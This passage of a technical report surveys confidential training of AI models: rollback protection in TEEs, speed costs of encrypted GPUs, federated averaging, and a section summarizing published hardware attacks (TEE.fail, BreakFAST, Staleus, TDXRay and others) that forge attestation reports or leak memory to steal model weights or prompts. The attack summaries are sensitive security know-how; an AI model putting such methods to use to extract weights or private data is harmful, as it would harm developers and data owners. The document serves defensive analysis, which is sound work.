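Some training methods are even more exposed because they correlate the noise in each round with the noise in earlier rounds, which lets them add less overall. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) warn in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that a server could repeat a round with different clients, some of them fake, to uncover the earlier noise and recover raw updates.

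To detect a rollback, the new TEE needs a record that the operator can't rewind. Confidential VMs have no such record of their own, so Sommer and colleagues use an outside service with a counter that only goes up. The storage system writes the counter's value into the saved data and, after a restart, compares the saved value with the service's counter. With a simulated network delay of 5 milliseconds, contacting the service after every operation reduced speed by 7 to 10%. Contacting it a few times a second reduced the slowdown for files to about 2.5%, but a crash could then lose the most recent writes.

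Forbidding all rollbacks would be impractical. Maurya and colleagues consider returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the run the most workable remedy when the loss suddenly jumps, as it did with Google's PaLM model. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* proposes rollbacks that auditors can trace, because an insider with permission to order one could abuse it. A job that uses private data should also keep its privacy budget outside the checkpoint, so that restoring old weights doesn't restore budget already used.

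### A failure in round 206

Daly and colleagues give an example of a rule that allows recovery without letting the operator see the same result twice. A program trains for 1,000 rounds and releases an anonymized model every 10 rounds. After every round, it saves encrypted recovery information, including the current model, the round number and the schedule of whose data it will use when. The machine fails in the middle of round 206.

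The last release was in round 200. A new TEE may resume from the state saved at the end of any round from 200 to 205, but resuming from round 200 means repeating five more rounds than resuming from round 205. The repeated rounds may use fresh noise, but the operator can't compare their results with the original ones, which never left the TEE.

The program must not resume from round 199's state, because it would then run round 200 again, draw new noise and release a second version of a model that the operator already has. With enough versions, the operator could average out the noise.

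The new TEE can determine how far back it may resume because the key service keeps a record of the recovery information for the latest release. The program can release a result only if it updates this record in the same step, so that either both happen or neither does. Otherwise an operator could crash the machine after the release in round 210 but before the update, then return to round 205 and obtain a second result for round 210. Nor can an operator obtain a second result by running two copies of the program. Both can train, but once one has released its result and changed the record, the other can no longer release its own.

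### The key service behind the rule

All this depends on the operator being unable to restore the key service to an earlier state. Cheu and colleagues describe the service as a group of TEEs that hold the same database in memory, containing both the decryption keys and the records of what each program has released. The TEEs use the RAFT protocol, in which a change counts only after a majority of the machines have recorded it, so the service survives the loss of a few machines. An operator could erase the records by restarting the whole group, but this would also destroy the keys and make the encrypted data useless.

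The same design makes a large outage dangerous, because if most of the machines fail together, the keys may be permanently lost, along with every checkpoint that depends on them. Google can collect new data from phones, but a developer three months into an expensive training run would surely want a backup of the key and would have to decide who may use it.

Takagi and Hasegawa avoid the replicated service by having a random selection of clients in each round verify that the server's TEE has the correct history before it combines their updates. A dishonest server can't pick its own fake clients as checkers, and the chance that a forged history passes can be as low as one in 100 million. This method needs only one server with a TEE, but it works only when training involves many clients.

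Even when releases are controlled, the operator can still crash the computation between them and repeat it. Kirschte and colleagues object to this in an earlier system, ElephantDP, because each repeat gives the operator another chance to measure how long the program takes. In a deliberately simple test with three training examples, adding a fourth measurably changed the running time. The objection also seems to apply to Google's rule, which allows rounds 201 to 205 to run again. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against timing leaks.

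Kirschte and colleagues' own system, which trains decision trees, records each input in external storage before the computation starts. After a crash, it accepts only that input and reuses the same random seed. Rerunning the computation therefore produces the same noise, so the operator cannot average it out over repeated runs.

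## What confidential training costs in speed

Hardware protection slows every training step. In measurements that two companies published in June 2026, a step took between 11% and 48% longer. Almost all of the extra time goes to moving commands and data. The arithmetic is barely slower, because a GPU calculates on unencrypted numbers in its own memory. In *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, took 7.04 seconds to carry out 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row with protection and 7.03 seconds without it.

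### Where the time goes

The CPU sends a GPU commands to run kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. On a protected machine, these commands travel through an encrypted channel. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai found that submitting each command to a B200 took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. With eight GPUs in one protected group, the difference rose to about 31 microseconds.

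Programs that send many short kernels slow down most. In a test with 181 submissions per step, modelled on text generation, protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid then used CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels once and replay it with a single command, and the protected step took only 4% longer than the unprotected one. Large training steps slow down proportionally less because each kernel does more work. For example, 5,000 submissions at 31 microseconds each would add 0.16 seconds to a 14-second step.

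Data moving between the CPU and the GPU passes through the bounce buffer, and the CPU has to encrypt it in software. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s, and Yin and Wang measured 11 GB/s, compared with the usual 55. Queuing and setup time limit speed more than the cipher does. A program's transfers run one after another, and each has a setup time that doesn't depend on its size. When Yin and Wang switched off the processor's widest encryption instructions, speed fell by only 3.4%. Programs normally do other work while data is being copied, but under protection the call that starts a copy blocks until the copy is complete.

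Most training jobs send little over this link during a step, because the weights stay in GPU memory. A job that keeps its weights in main memory would slow down much more. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the single-GPU system by Yuan and colleagues would send at least 480 GB across the link in every step. Sending 480 GB takes 48 seconds at 10 GB/s and about 9 seconds at 55 GB/s.

On Blackwell, encryption also slows the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18% less bandwidth, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds to arrive, up from 3.7. Blackwell's confidential mode also disables multicast, in which the switch that connects the GPUs adds up their values on the way. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that the switch lies outside the protected area, so it can't read the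 values to add them. The GPUs have to add them instead, which means sending more data.

### An early estimate for data-parallel training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, January 2025, later revised), the first detailed study of training on several protected GPUs, found much larger slowdowns. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds the whole model, works on its own examples and then sums its gradients with those of the other GPUs. NVIDIA had not released a driver that encrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs, so the researchers emulated one with their own GPU code. On single-GPU jobs, their emulation came within 1.3% on average of a real protected H100 for language models and within 16% for image models. Single-GPU jobs could not test the emulation of traffic between GPUs, which was the subject of the study.

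The GPUs pass gradients around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, one sum takes $2(n-1)$ rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. PyTorch, the software they used, divides the gradients into buckets and starts summing each bucket as soon as it is full. With $k$ buckets, each GPU has to perform

$$4k(n-1)$$

encryptions and decryptions per training step. On four GPUs, that means 60 for ResNet-50, a small image model with five buckets, but 1,704 for the language model GPT-2-XL with 142.

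Across six models on four GPUs, a protected training step took 8.68 times as long on average as an unprotected one. GPT-2-XL had the largest slowdown in the headline results, at 41.6 times, and on eight GPUs its slowdown reached 81.8 times. Lee and colleagues used larger buckets to reduce the number of sums for GPT-2-XL to nine. Each sum took 1.6 times as long to protect, but the total encryption overhead fell by 90%. The model still trained 3.03 times slower on four GPUs than without protection. Doubling the bucket size again was slower, because it saved only one more sum and each sum took much longer.

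These numbers are for a product that NVIDIA never sold, because Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted. The GPT-2-XL test also gave each GPU only one example at a time, so the GPUs did very little computation for each full exchange of gradients.

### Measurements on protected servers

Asad and Grunseid compared training speed on one eight-B200 machine with and without NVIDIA's own encryption. Encryption raised the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a dense model with 41 billion parameters, which uses all its weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, the time rose from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds. Encryption slowed the dense model more when it trained in FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16.

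Verma and Drean tested one server with eight H200s and another with eight B300s. They work for Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs. They reported lost throughput, which the table shows as added time per step, so a loss of 18% appears as a 22% longer step. Their figures come from a single run in each mode.

| Study | GPUs | Training job | Time per step, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
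| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default buckets | 41.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, larger buckets | 3.03 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same model in FP8 | 1.24 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 1.11 |
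| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 |

For full training on a single current server, it seems reasonable to plan for each step to take 10 to 30% longer. LoRA needs a larger percentage allowance. It does less arithmetic because it computes no gradients for the frozen weights, but Verma and Drean point out that the system still has to coordinate each step in much the same way. The fixed delays therefore make up a larger share of each step.

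### Why the figures differ

Most of the gap between 41.6 and 1.13 probably comes from how the GPUs encrypt and how often they communicate. Lee and colleagues ran their encryption as ordinary GPU code, whereas Blackwell has dedicated circuits for it. The slowdown also depends on how a job divides its model. On two GPUs, Lee and colleagues measured a 21% slowdown for GPT-2-XL with fully sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. The slowdown was 62% for data-parallel training with the best bucket size.

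The smaller slowdowns on real hardware are harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of their slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But a 10% loss of bandwidth lengthens communication by about 11%, which can't make a whole step 13% longer. Even with an 18% loss, communication would have to take up about 60% of the step to cause that slowdown. The H200 results also point to another cause, because full training still took 22% longer on that machine, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

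Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect the delay comes from setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware, which would take about as long whether or not the GPUs encrypt the data. If they are right, developers would save more time by making fewer, larger exchanges than by speeding up encryption.

The FP8 result is also puzzling. Asad and Grunseid argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step while the traffic stays the same, so communication takes a larger share of the time. Their own times don't fit this, because the unprotected FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 16-bit one. FP8 training also needs extra small operations to rescale its numbers, and the fixed delay on each may partly explain the result.

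Newer hardware does not necessarily lose a smaller percentage of its speed. In Verma and Drean's tests, submitting a kernel with protection on took about twice as long on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on the B300. Yin and Wang ran the same inference software on two Blackwell GPUs and found a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 but 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, but the delays on the link to the CPU stayed the same, so they made up a larger share of the total time.

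Their B300 study covers only inference, where protection reduced throughput by 13 to 27% on most of the demanding workloads. Much of that loss came from software, and in one test changing a single scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss. Asad and Grunseid reduced the overhead of well-configured inference to between 1 and 3%, and Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4 to 8% on an H100. According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell but hasn't published the underlying measurements. Well-tuned inference can come close to that, but none of the training runs did.

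### Beyond one server

Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, but the evidence doesn't cover the network between servers. Network cards can't read GPU memory in confidential mode, so gradients for another server have to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to its GPU. The transfers between GPU and CPU at both ends use the slow encrypted link.

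As a rough estimate, suppose two servers each hold a copy of Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients, which take up 82 GB at two bytes per parameter. Eight GPUs sending 10 GB/s each would need about one second to send the gradients, and the other server's GPUs would need another second to receive them. This would add 6 to 13% to a 15.8-second step, depending on how much the sending and receiving overlap. The estimate leaves out the encryption between the two VMs, and with many servers the volume per GPU nearly doubles.

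A badly configured system could be far slower. When NVLink was off in Yin and Wang's tests, the communication software fell back on an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 10 MB/s. Over NVLink, two protected B300s exchanged data at 510 GB/s.

All these studies used a single server. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but there seems to be no published measurement of confidential training across several servers. If the single-server figures also held across several servers, a 13% slowdown would add a week to a 54-day run like Meta's for Llama 3, and a 27% slowdown would add two weeks.

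Hardware makers hope to remove the detour with TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes AMD's version. The device first proves its identity to the confidential VM, which checks the device's firmware, and hardware encrypts the link between them. The device may then read and write the VM's private memory directly, so data no longer has to be copied through the bounce buffer or encrypted in software. For training across servers, both the GPU and the network card would have to support the protocol, and the customer would also have to trust the card's firmware. Asad and Grunseid could not yet use it on their system in June 2026, and Sommer and colleagues wrote in October that it was not yet widely available commercially.

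Rack-scale encryption avoids part of the problem, because the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack can exchange gradients without using the network. A job that needs several racks would still have to send gradients between them over the network. NVIDIA's product page gives no figure for the slowdown from rack-scale encryption.

### Who trains this way

There is little public evidence of anyone training a large model inside TEEs. Verma and Drean mention that Tinfoil worked with Workshop Labs on post-training Kimi K2-Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, on protected Hopper GPUs. Post-training is the additional training that follows a model's main run. Protected jobs on very large models are therefore possible, though Verma and Drean give no speed for this one. Kimi K2-Thinking's original weights were already public, so the purpose was presumably to protect the new training data or the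 adapted model.

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a model from scratch this way. These companies seldom describe their security in detail, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none has. But a full run this way on Hopper or Blackwell would have been difficult, because it would have had no direct network access to GPU memory.

Commercial products have concentrated on inference. For example, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes Model Vault as a way to keep customers' data hidden from Cohere itself. In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets model developers run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Those workloads could include training, but the launch does not show that anyone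 has used the product for a large training run.

### Training without trusted hardware

Cryptography can protect training without a trusted chip, but so far only for small models. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed 651 seconds on an H200 for one LoRA training step with 16 texts, on a language model with two layers. The best earlier method took 5,238 seconds on the same hardware. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) extrapolates from results with that earlier method and estimates about 4,455 seconds per example for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. An eightfold speedup like *FELID*'s would still leave more than nine minutes per example. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a tiny network from scratch to recognize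 handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes, and the network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for ordinary training. The main alternative to homomorphic encryption is multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate on shares of the data that reveal nothing individually. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used it to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and came within 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. It ran 26 times faster than full fine-tuning under multi-party computation, but it relies on an independent party to supply random numbers in advance.

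## How trusted hardware has been broken

Confidential training depends on processors that prevent their operator from accessing what runs inside them. Since October 2025, researchers have published at least seven attacks on the Intel and AMD processors that run confidential VMs. One requires physical access to the server, and four require control of the host's software. The other two only monitor which parts of memory a program uses.

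### What a forged report gives an attacker

A VM's memory is divided into pages, usually of 4 KB. One page holds 2,048 weights at two bytes each, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill about 34 million pages. An attack that leaks a single page reveals almost nothing about the model, though the page might contain a key or part of a private document.

A forged attestation report is much worse, because it gets the key service to release the weight key. An attacker who can sign reports only has to copy in the measurements of the approved software and add their own public key. A cloud operator, who already stores the encrypted weights, could then decrypt the whole model outside any TEE. The same forgery would expose checkpoints and any dataset whose owner releases keys based on a report.

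An attacker may not need access to the machine that trains the model. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker who has copied the encrypted files can extract a signing key from their own server and use it to impersonate the protected machine.

### Physical access

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the traffic. Earlier research put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. It works with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

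The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so if the processor writes the same value to the same place twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. An attacker can therefore recognize a repeated value without decrypting it. When Intel's attestation software signs something, it builds a small table and reads entries in an order that depends on a secret number. Chuang and colleagues observed a single signature and matched the ciphertext of each read to an entry in the table, which revealed the secret number and, through it, the signing key.

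This key certifies the attestation reports of the whole machine, which had Intel's highest trust status at the time. With it, the researchers could sign valid TDX reports for software that ran without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't have to break the GPU, because a GPU's report doesn't prove which computer the GPU is in. They demonstrated the attack on dstack, Phala Network's system, by running a notebook server and a language model's chat interface outside any TEE. Neither was a training job, but a key service for training would rely on the same reports.

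AMD's Zen 5 processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, so attackers can't look for patterns in it with software alone. An interposer can still read the ciphertext, and Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM. This is less serious than their attack on Intel, where they obtained the key that attestation depends on.

Intel's official response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. Two earlier interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted the third generation. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can't change how these chips encrypt memory, so a fix will have to wait for new hardware. That hardware won't be simple to design, because Intel's older SGX on PCs used stronger encryption but supported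 only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel adopted deterministic encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB, and large training jobs need that much memory.

### Control of the host software

Attacks from a malicious hypervisor are the most embarrassing for vendors, who explicitly promise protection against them. AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a small security processor inside the chip. This processor produces the attestation reports and sets up a table that records who may use each page of memory. Three of the attacks interfere with the security processor's connection to the rest of the chip.

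The motherboard's firmware, which AMD doesn't trust, configures part of this connection. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) shows that malicious firmware can misdirect the security processor's messages while the processor is setting up the table. The table stays blank, so the hypervisor can read and change the VM's memory and forge its attestation report.

*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor change settings that the hypervisor isn't allowed to touch. The attack switches off a barrier that keeps other devices out of the VM's memory. It also forges reports and turns on debug mode, which is meant for developers and opens a VM to inspection. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changes a setting so that the security processor works with outdated copies of data. This lets the hypervisor turn on debug mode in a VM that has already passed attestation.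 By then the key service has sent the weight key, and the attacker can read it from memory. Both attacks worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

Modern processor cores can run two threads (streams of instructions) at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting that both threads share. An attacker on one thread can use it to shift the other thread's stack pointer, which a program uses to find its intermediate results and the place to continue after a function call. The researchers recovered a private key, logged in without the password and gained administrator rights inside a confidential VM. Those rights would usually be enough to read the model's weights. The attack affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, but only if the operator lets cores run two threads. Theobald (2026), writing for the research center CISPA, reports that AMD has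 released microcode patches.

This list is not evidence that Intel's processors are safer than AMD's. Schlüter and colleagues first looked at both companies but gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published enough to work with. When reviewers got to examine Intel's TDX code for *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), they found bugs and wrote working exploits for some of them.

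The host can also attack through data it legitimately supplies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes one such attack, called BadAML. The host gives each VM tables that describe the hardware, which can contain small programs that the VM's operating system runs with access to private memory. Attestation can expose a malicious table only if the platform measures the table and the customer knows the correct measurement. According to the post, Google Cloud publishes no signed values for these tables.

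Software flaws can at least be patched, but the key service has to refuse unpatched machines, just as it has to refuse outdated programs. Reports include version numbers so that it can identify them. Raising the minimum version could interrupt a long training run, since a job on an outdated machine would have to save a checkpoint and restart elsewhere.

### Watching memory accesses

Encryption hides what is in memory but not which addresses a program uses. TDXRay, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), exploits this on Intel TDX. A malicious hypervisor can temporarily block memory pages and note which one the VM tries to use next. It can then test the processor's cache to narrow the location to 64 bytes. The attack worked on the Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids generations of Xeon.

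The researchers' main target was the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. It usually runs on the CPU, so the GPU's protections don't help. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OTRO* why it leaks. A typical tokenizer starts with single characters and merges them into longer pieces, looking in a table at each step. The tables stay in the same place until the program restarts, so an attacker who has mapped them once can translate each later lookup back into text. Prompts that TDXRay reconstructed this way were more than 90% similar to the originals.

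Hornetz and colleagues tested only inference. A training program that tokenizes private documents inside the VM makes the same kind of lookups, so the attack would probably work there too and could expose far more text. In training, though, the data's owner can easily avoid this by tokenizing the documents before encrypting and uploading them. Later lookups based on the tokens normally happen in GPU memory, where the host can't watch them.

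The weights are less exposed to this kind of attack, since multiplying matrices accesses the same addresses whatever numbers they contain. But Hornetz and colleagues also recovered a key from an older style of AES program that uses lookup tables, so a training job whose encryption library uses such tables could leak the key to its weights.

The remedy is code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. For a tokenizer, that can mean oblivious RAM, which shuffles data and adds dummy accesses so that the addresses reveal nothing. Lee and colleagues report that a simple version made tokenization 53 to 369 times slower in the TDXRay tests. Their tuned version was still 19.3 times slower, and users waited about three times as long for the first word of an answer. Hornetz and colleagues nevertheless call the slowdown acceptable, because tokenization is a small part of the total work. That argument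 is stronger for training, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

*OTRO* removes most of the delay. Because the tables never change, the system can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. On a TDX machine with an H100, it matched the speed of an unprotected tokenizer for three of the four models at typical prompt lengths. An observer can still see how long the text is.

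*SNPeek* (Zhang, 2026) shows that AMD's SEV-SNP has a similar problem. The attack targeted privacy applications in areas such as advertising and inference, and it combined observation of the VM with fake participants. It worked even when the application implemented differential privacy correctly, because differential privacy protects only the program's results and the attacker watches how the program behaves while producing them. The attack was not on a training job, but training on users' data inside a TEE depends on the same guarantee. Google's federated learning servers rely on these chips, and its researchers worked on both SNPeek and TDXRay.

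| Attack | What the attacker needs | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel Xeon, 4th generation to Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation key; on AMD, keys from a program in the VM | None for current chips |
| StackWarp | Control of the host, two threads per core | AMD Zen 1 to 5 | Private key, administrator rights in the VM | Microcode patches |
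| Fabricked | Control of hypervisor and firmware | AMD EPYC | VM memory, forged reports | AMD acknowledged the flaw; the paper outlines two fixes |
| BreakFAST | Control of the hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and 5 | Forged reports, debug mode | AMD security advisory |
| Staleus | Control of the hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and 5 | VM memory, debug mode | AMD security advisory |
| TDXRay | Control of the hypervisor, observation only | Three Intel Xeon generations | Users' prompts, an AES key | Changes to software; a full fix needs new hardware |
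| SNPeek | Control of the hypervisor, observation only | AMD with SEV-SNP | Private data despite differential privacy | Changes to software |

### What the vendors promise

AMD accepted BreakFAST and Staleus as flaws in its product, but said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind remain outside the scope of its protections. It plans no mitigation for them. Intel also stated that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies also exclude side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing and memory accesses. AMD responded to the Intel attack in its own notice, *TDXRay* (2026), saying that the techniques were already known and advising developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

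The vendors have been consistent about this, but it leaves a gap for anyone who wants protection from a cloud operator. The operator controls the hypervisor and has physical access to the servers, and the vendors' promise covers only part of what it could do. A large provider has strong reasons not to attack its own customers, and its guards make it hard for outsiders to reach a server. Many projects can reasonably rely on this, but doing so means trusting the operator.

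### Proving where a machine is

Attestation shows what is running but not where, so a server in a basement can produce a report as valid as one from a guarded data center. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose adding a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that the cloud provider certifies as its own. Software in the virtual machine obtains one statement from Intel's hardware and another from this module. A customer then checks that the measurements in the two statements match, which shows that both came from the same machine. The researchers built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. The design doesn't yet suit AMD hardware, whose reports measure software only at launch.

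Cloud providers have made uneven progress. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds that Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that a VM runs there, while Google Cloud's ordinary TDX reports have no such signature. Intel has specified a way for any hosting company to sign for the processors it owns, but had not released the tools when the post appeared. A separate industry project, also called Proof of Cloud, so far relies on people inspecting machines in person.

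A list of approved machines is simpler. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations, and several blockchain networks introduced lists of approved operators after the attacks. This seems an obvious precaution for a developer who rents a known cluster for months, because the key service can store the identity of every processor in the cluster and reject any report signed with another chip's key.

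Neither method stops an attacker inside the approved data center. According to the post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so one insider with access to the right rack might be enough. Governments can also compel a provider to cooperate and forbid it from telling the customer. Proof of location therefore protects well against thieves elsewhere but poorly against the government where the servers are.

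### RAND's security levels

How much a developer needs to worry about these attacks depends on who might try to steal the model. RAND (2024) divides attackers into five categories by their resources and defines a security level for each. For example, a system at Security Level 3 (SL3) should withstand attackers in the third category and below. In the talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI, a lead of the task force behind the SL5 standard describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a state attacking a priority target.

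RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including side channels, physical access to systems and breaking hardware protections. The experts disagreed especially about how feasible side-channel attacks are. Many also thought insiders were a major risk, which makes the exclusion of physical attacks harder to accept. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years.

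The speaker in *Security* estimated that most frontier developers had nearly completed SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies don't publish their level, so this is one person's impression. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* agrees that current best practice falls short of SL5.

### What SL5 asks of accelerators

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, which would handle only ciphertext. Each accelerator would keep its keys in a separate secure component, control which memory the host may access, and verify other accelerators directly before exchanging data with them. The CPU attacks described above would then no longer expose the weights, but private text would still be at risk if the CPU tokenized it.

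Commercial hardware provides only part of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks still depend on a TEE in the CPU. They also want protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the processor cores and the accelerator's memory. For example, the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

The standard also requires the accelerator to run only signed code. A compromised host could still combine harmless signed operations into a sequence that leaks the model, and current accelerators have no defence against this. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible solutions. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these can't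 leak data, even in combination. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would be more work for the developer.

As a backstop, the standard physically limits how fast data can leave the area where the weights are. At an illustrative limit of 10 kilobytes per second, the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than five months to leave. The limit would work even against an attack that nobody noticed, as long as the model is much larger than the results that need to leave.

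These rules would make training much harder. Researchers couldn't edit code interactively next to the weights, and each protected area would have to stay within one facility. Developers would have to move large amounts of data between facilities on encrypted disks, which might make training across several sites impossible. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Chip makers take years to design new security features, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

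## Federated learning and secure aggregation

Confidential training gathers the data on protected machines, so one successful attack on the hardware can expose all of it. Federated learning leaves the raw data with its owners and collects only model updates. The server can still learn a lot from a single client's update, so secure aggregation shows it only the sum of all clients' updates.

### Federated averaging

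McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and goes through them one or more times, adjusting its copy of the weights after every batch.
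3. Client $k$ sends back its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total across all clients in the round. A phone with 300 sentences counts three times as much as a phone with 100.

If every client took one step, using all its data at once, the average would equal one ordinary training step on the combined data. But each step would need its own round, and communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less and to take part only while charging and on free wi-fi. They therefore let clients take many steps in each round. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends anything. In their experiments, taking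 more steps per round reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two digit-recognition models gave a bad model when the two had started training from different random weights. When both started from the same weights, the average did better on the full dataset than either model alone. Federated averaging relies on this shared starting point, since all clients in a round start from the same weights.

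### Phones and institutions

Training across phones involves millions of clients that are available only some of the time. Daly and colleagues report that Google used its earlier federated system to train a Japanese language model for its Android keyboard in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for example because somebody unplugged the phone. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to take part, so the model learned from a skewed sample of users.

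Training across institutions involves perhaps a handful of clients, each with a lot of data and a reliable server. Daly and colleagues mention systems that train on medical records from several hospitals and others that use several banks' data to learn to detect fraud. These clients can take part in every round, and they know who the other participants are. Having few clients makes training easier to organize but, as shown below, makes it harder to hide one client's contribution in a sum.

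### Fine-tuning with adapters

Clients can also fine-tune a large language model together. In FedIT, which *AFLoRA* (2025) treats as the standard baseline, each client keeps a frozen copy of the base model and trains only the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. The client uploads these two matrices, the server averages each separately, and the clients continue training from the averages. The private text never leaves the client, and each client needs to download the base model only once. But every client has to store and run the whole base model, so for large models the method suits hospitals much better than phones.

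Averaging the matrices separately introduces an error, because the adapter changes the model by the product $BA$. Suppose each matrix is a single number. Client 1 has $B=1$ and $A=3$, and client 2 has $B=3$ and $A=1$, so both want to change the weight by 3. The server averages each matrix to 2, and the weight changes by 4. In general, if $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data and a bar marks an average, the error is

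$$\sum_k p_k B_k A_k - \bar{B}\bar{A} = \sum_k p_k (B_k - \bar{B})(A_k - \bar{A})$$

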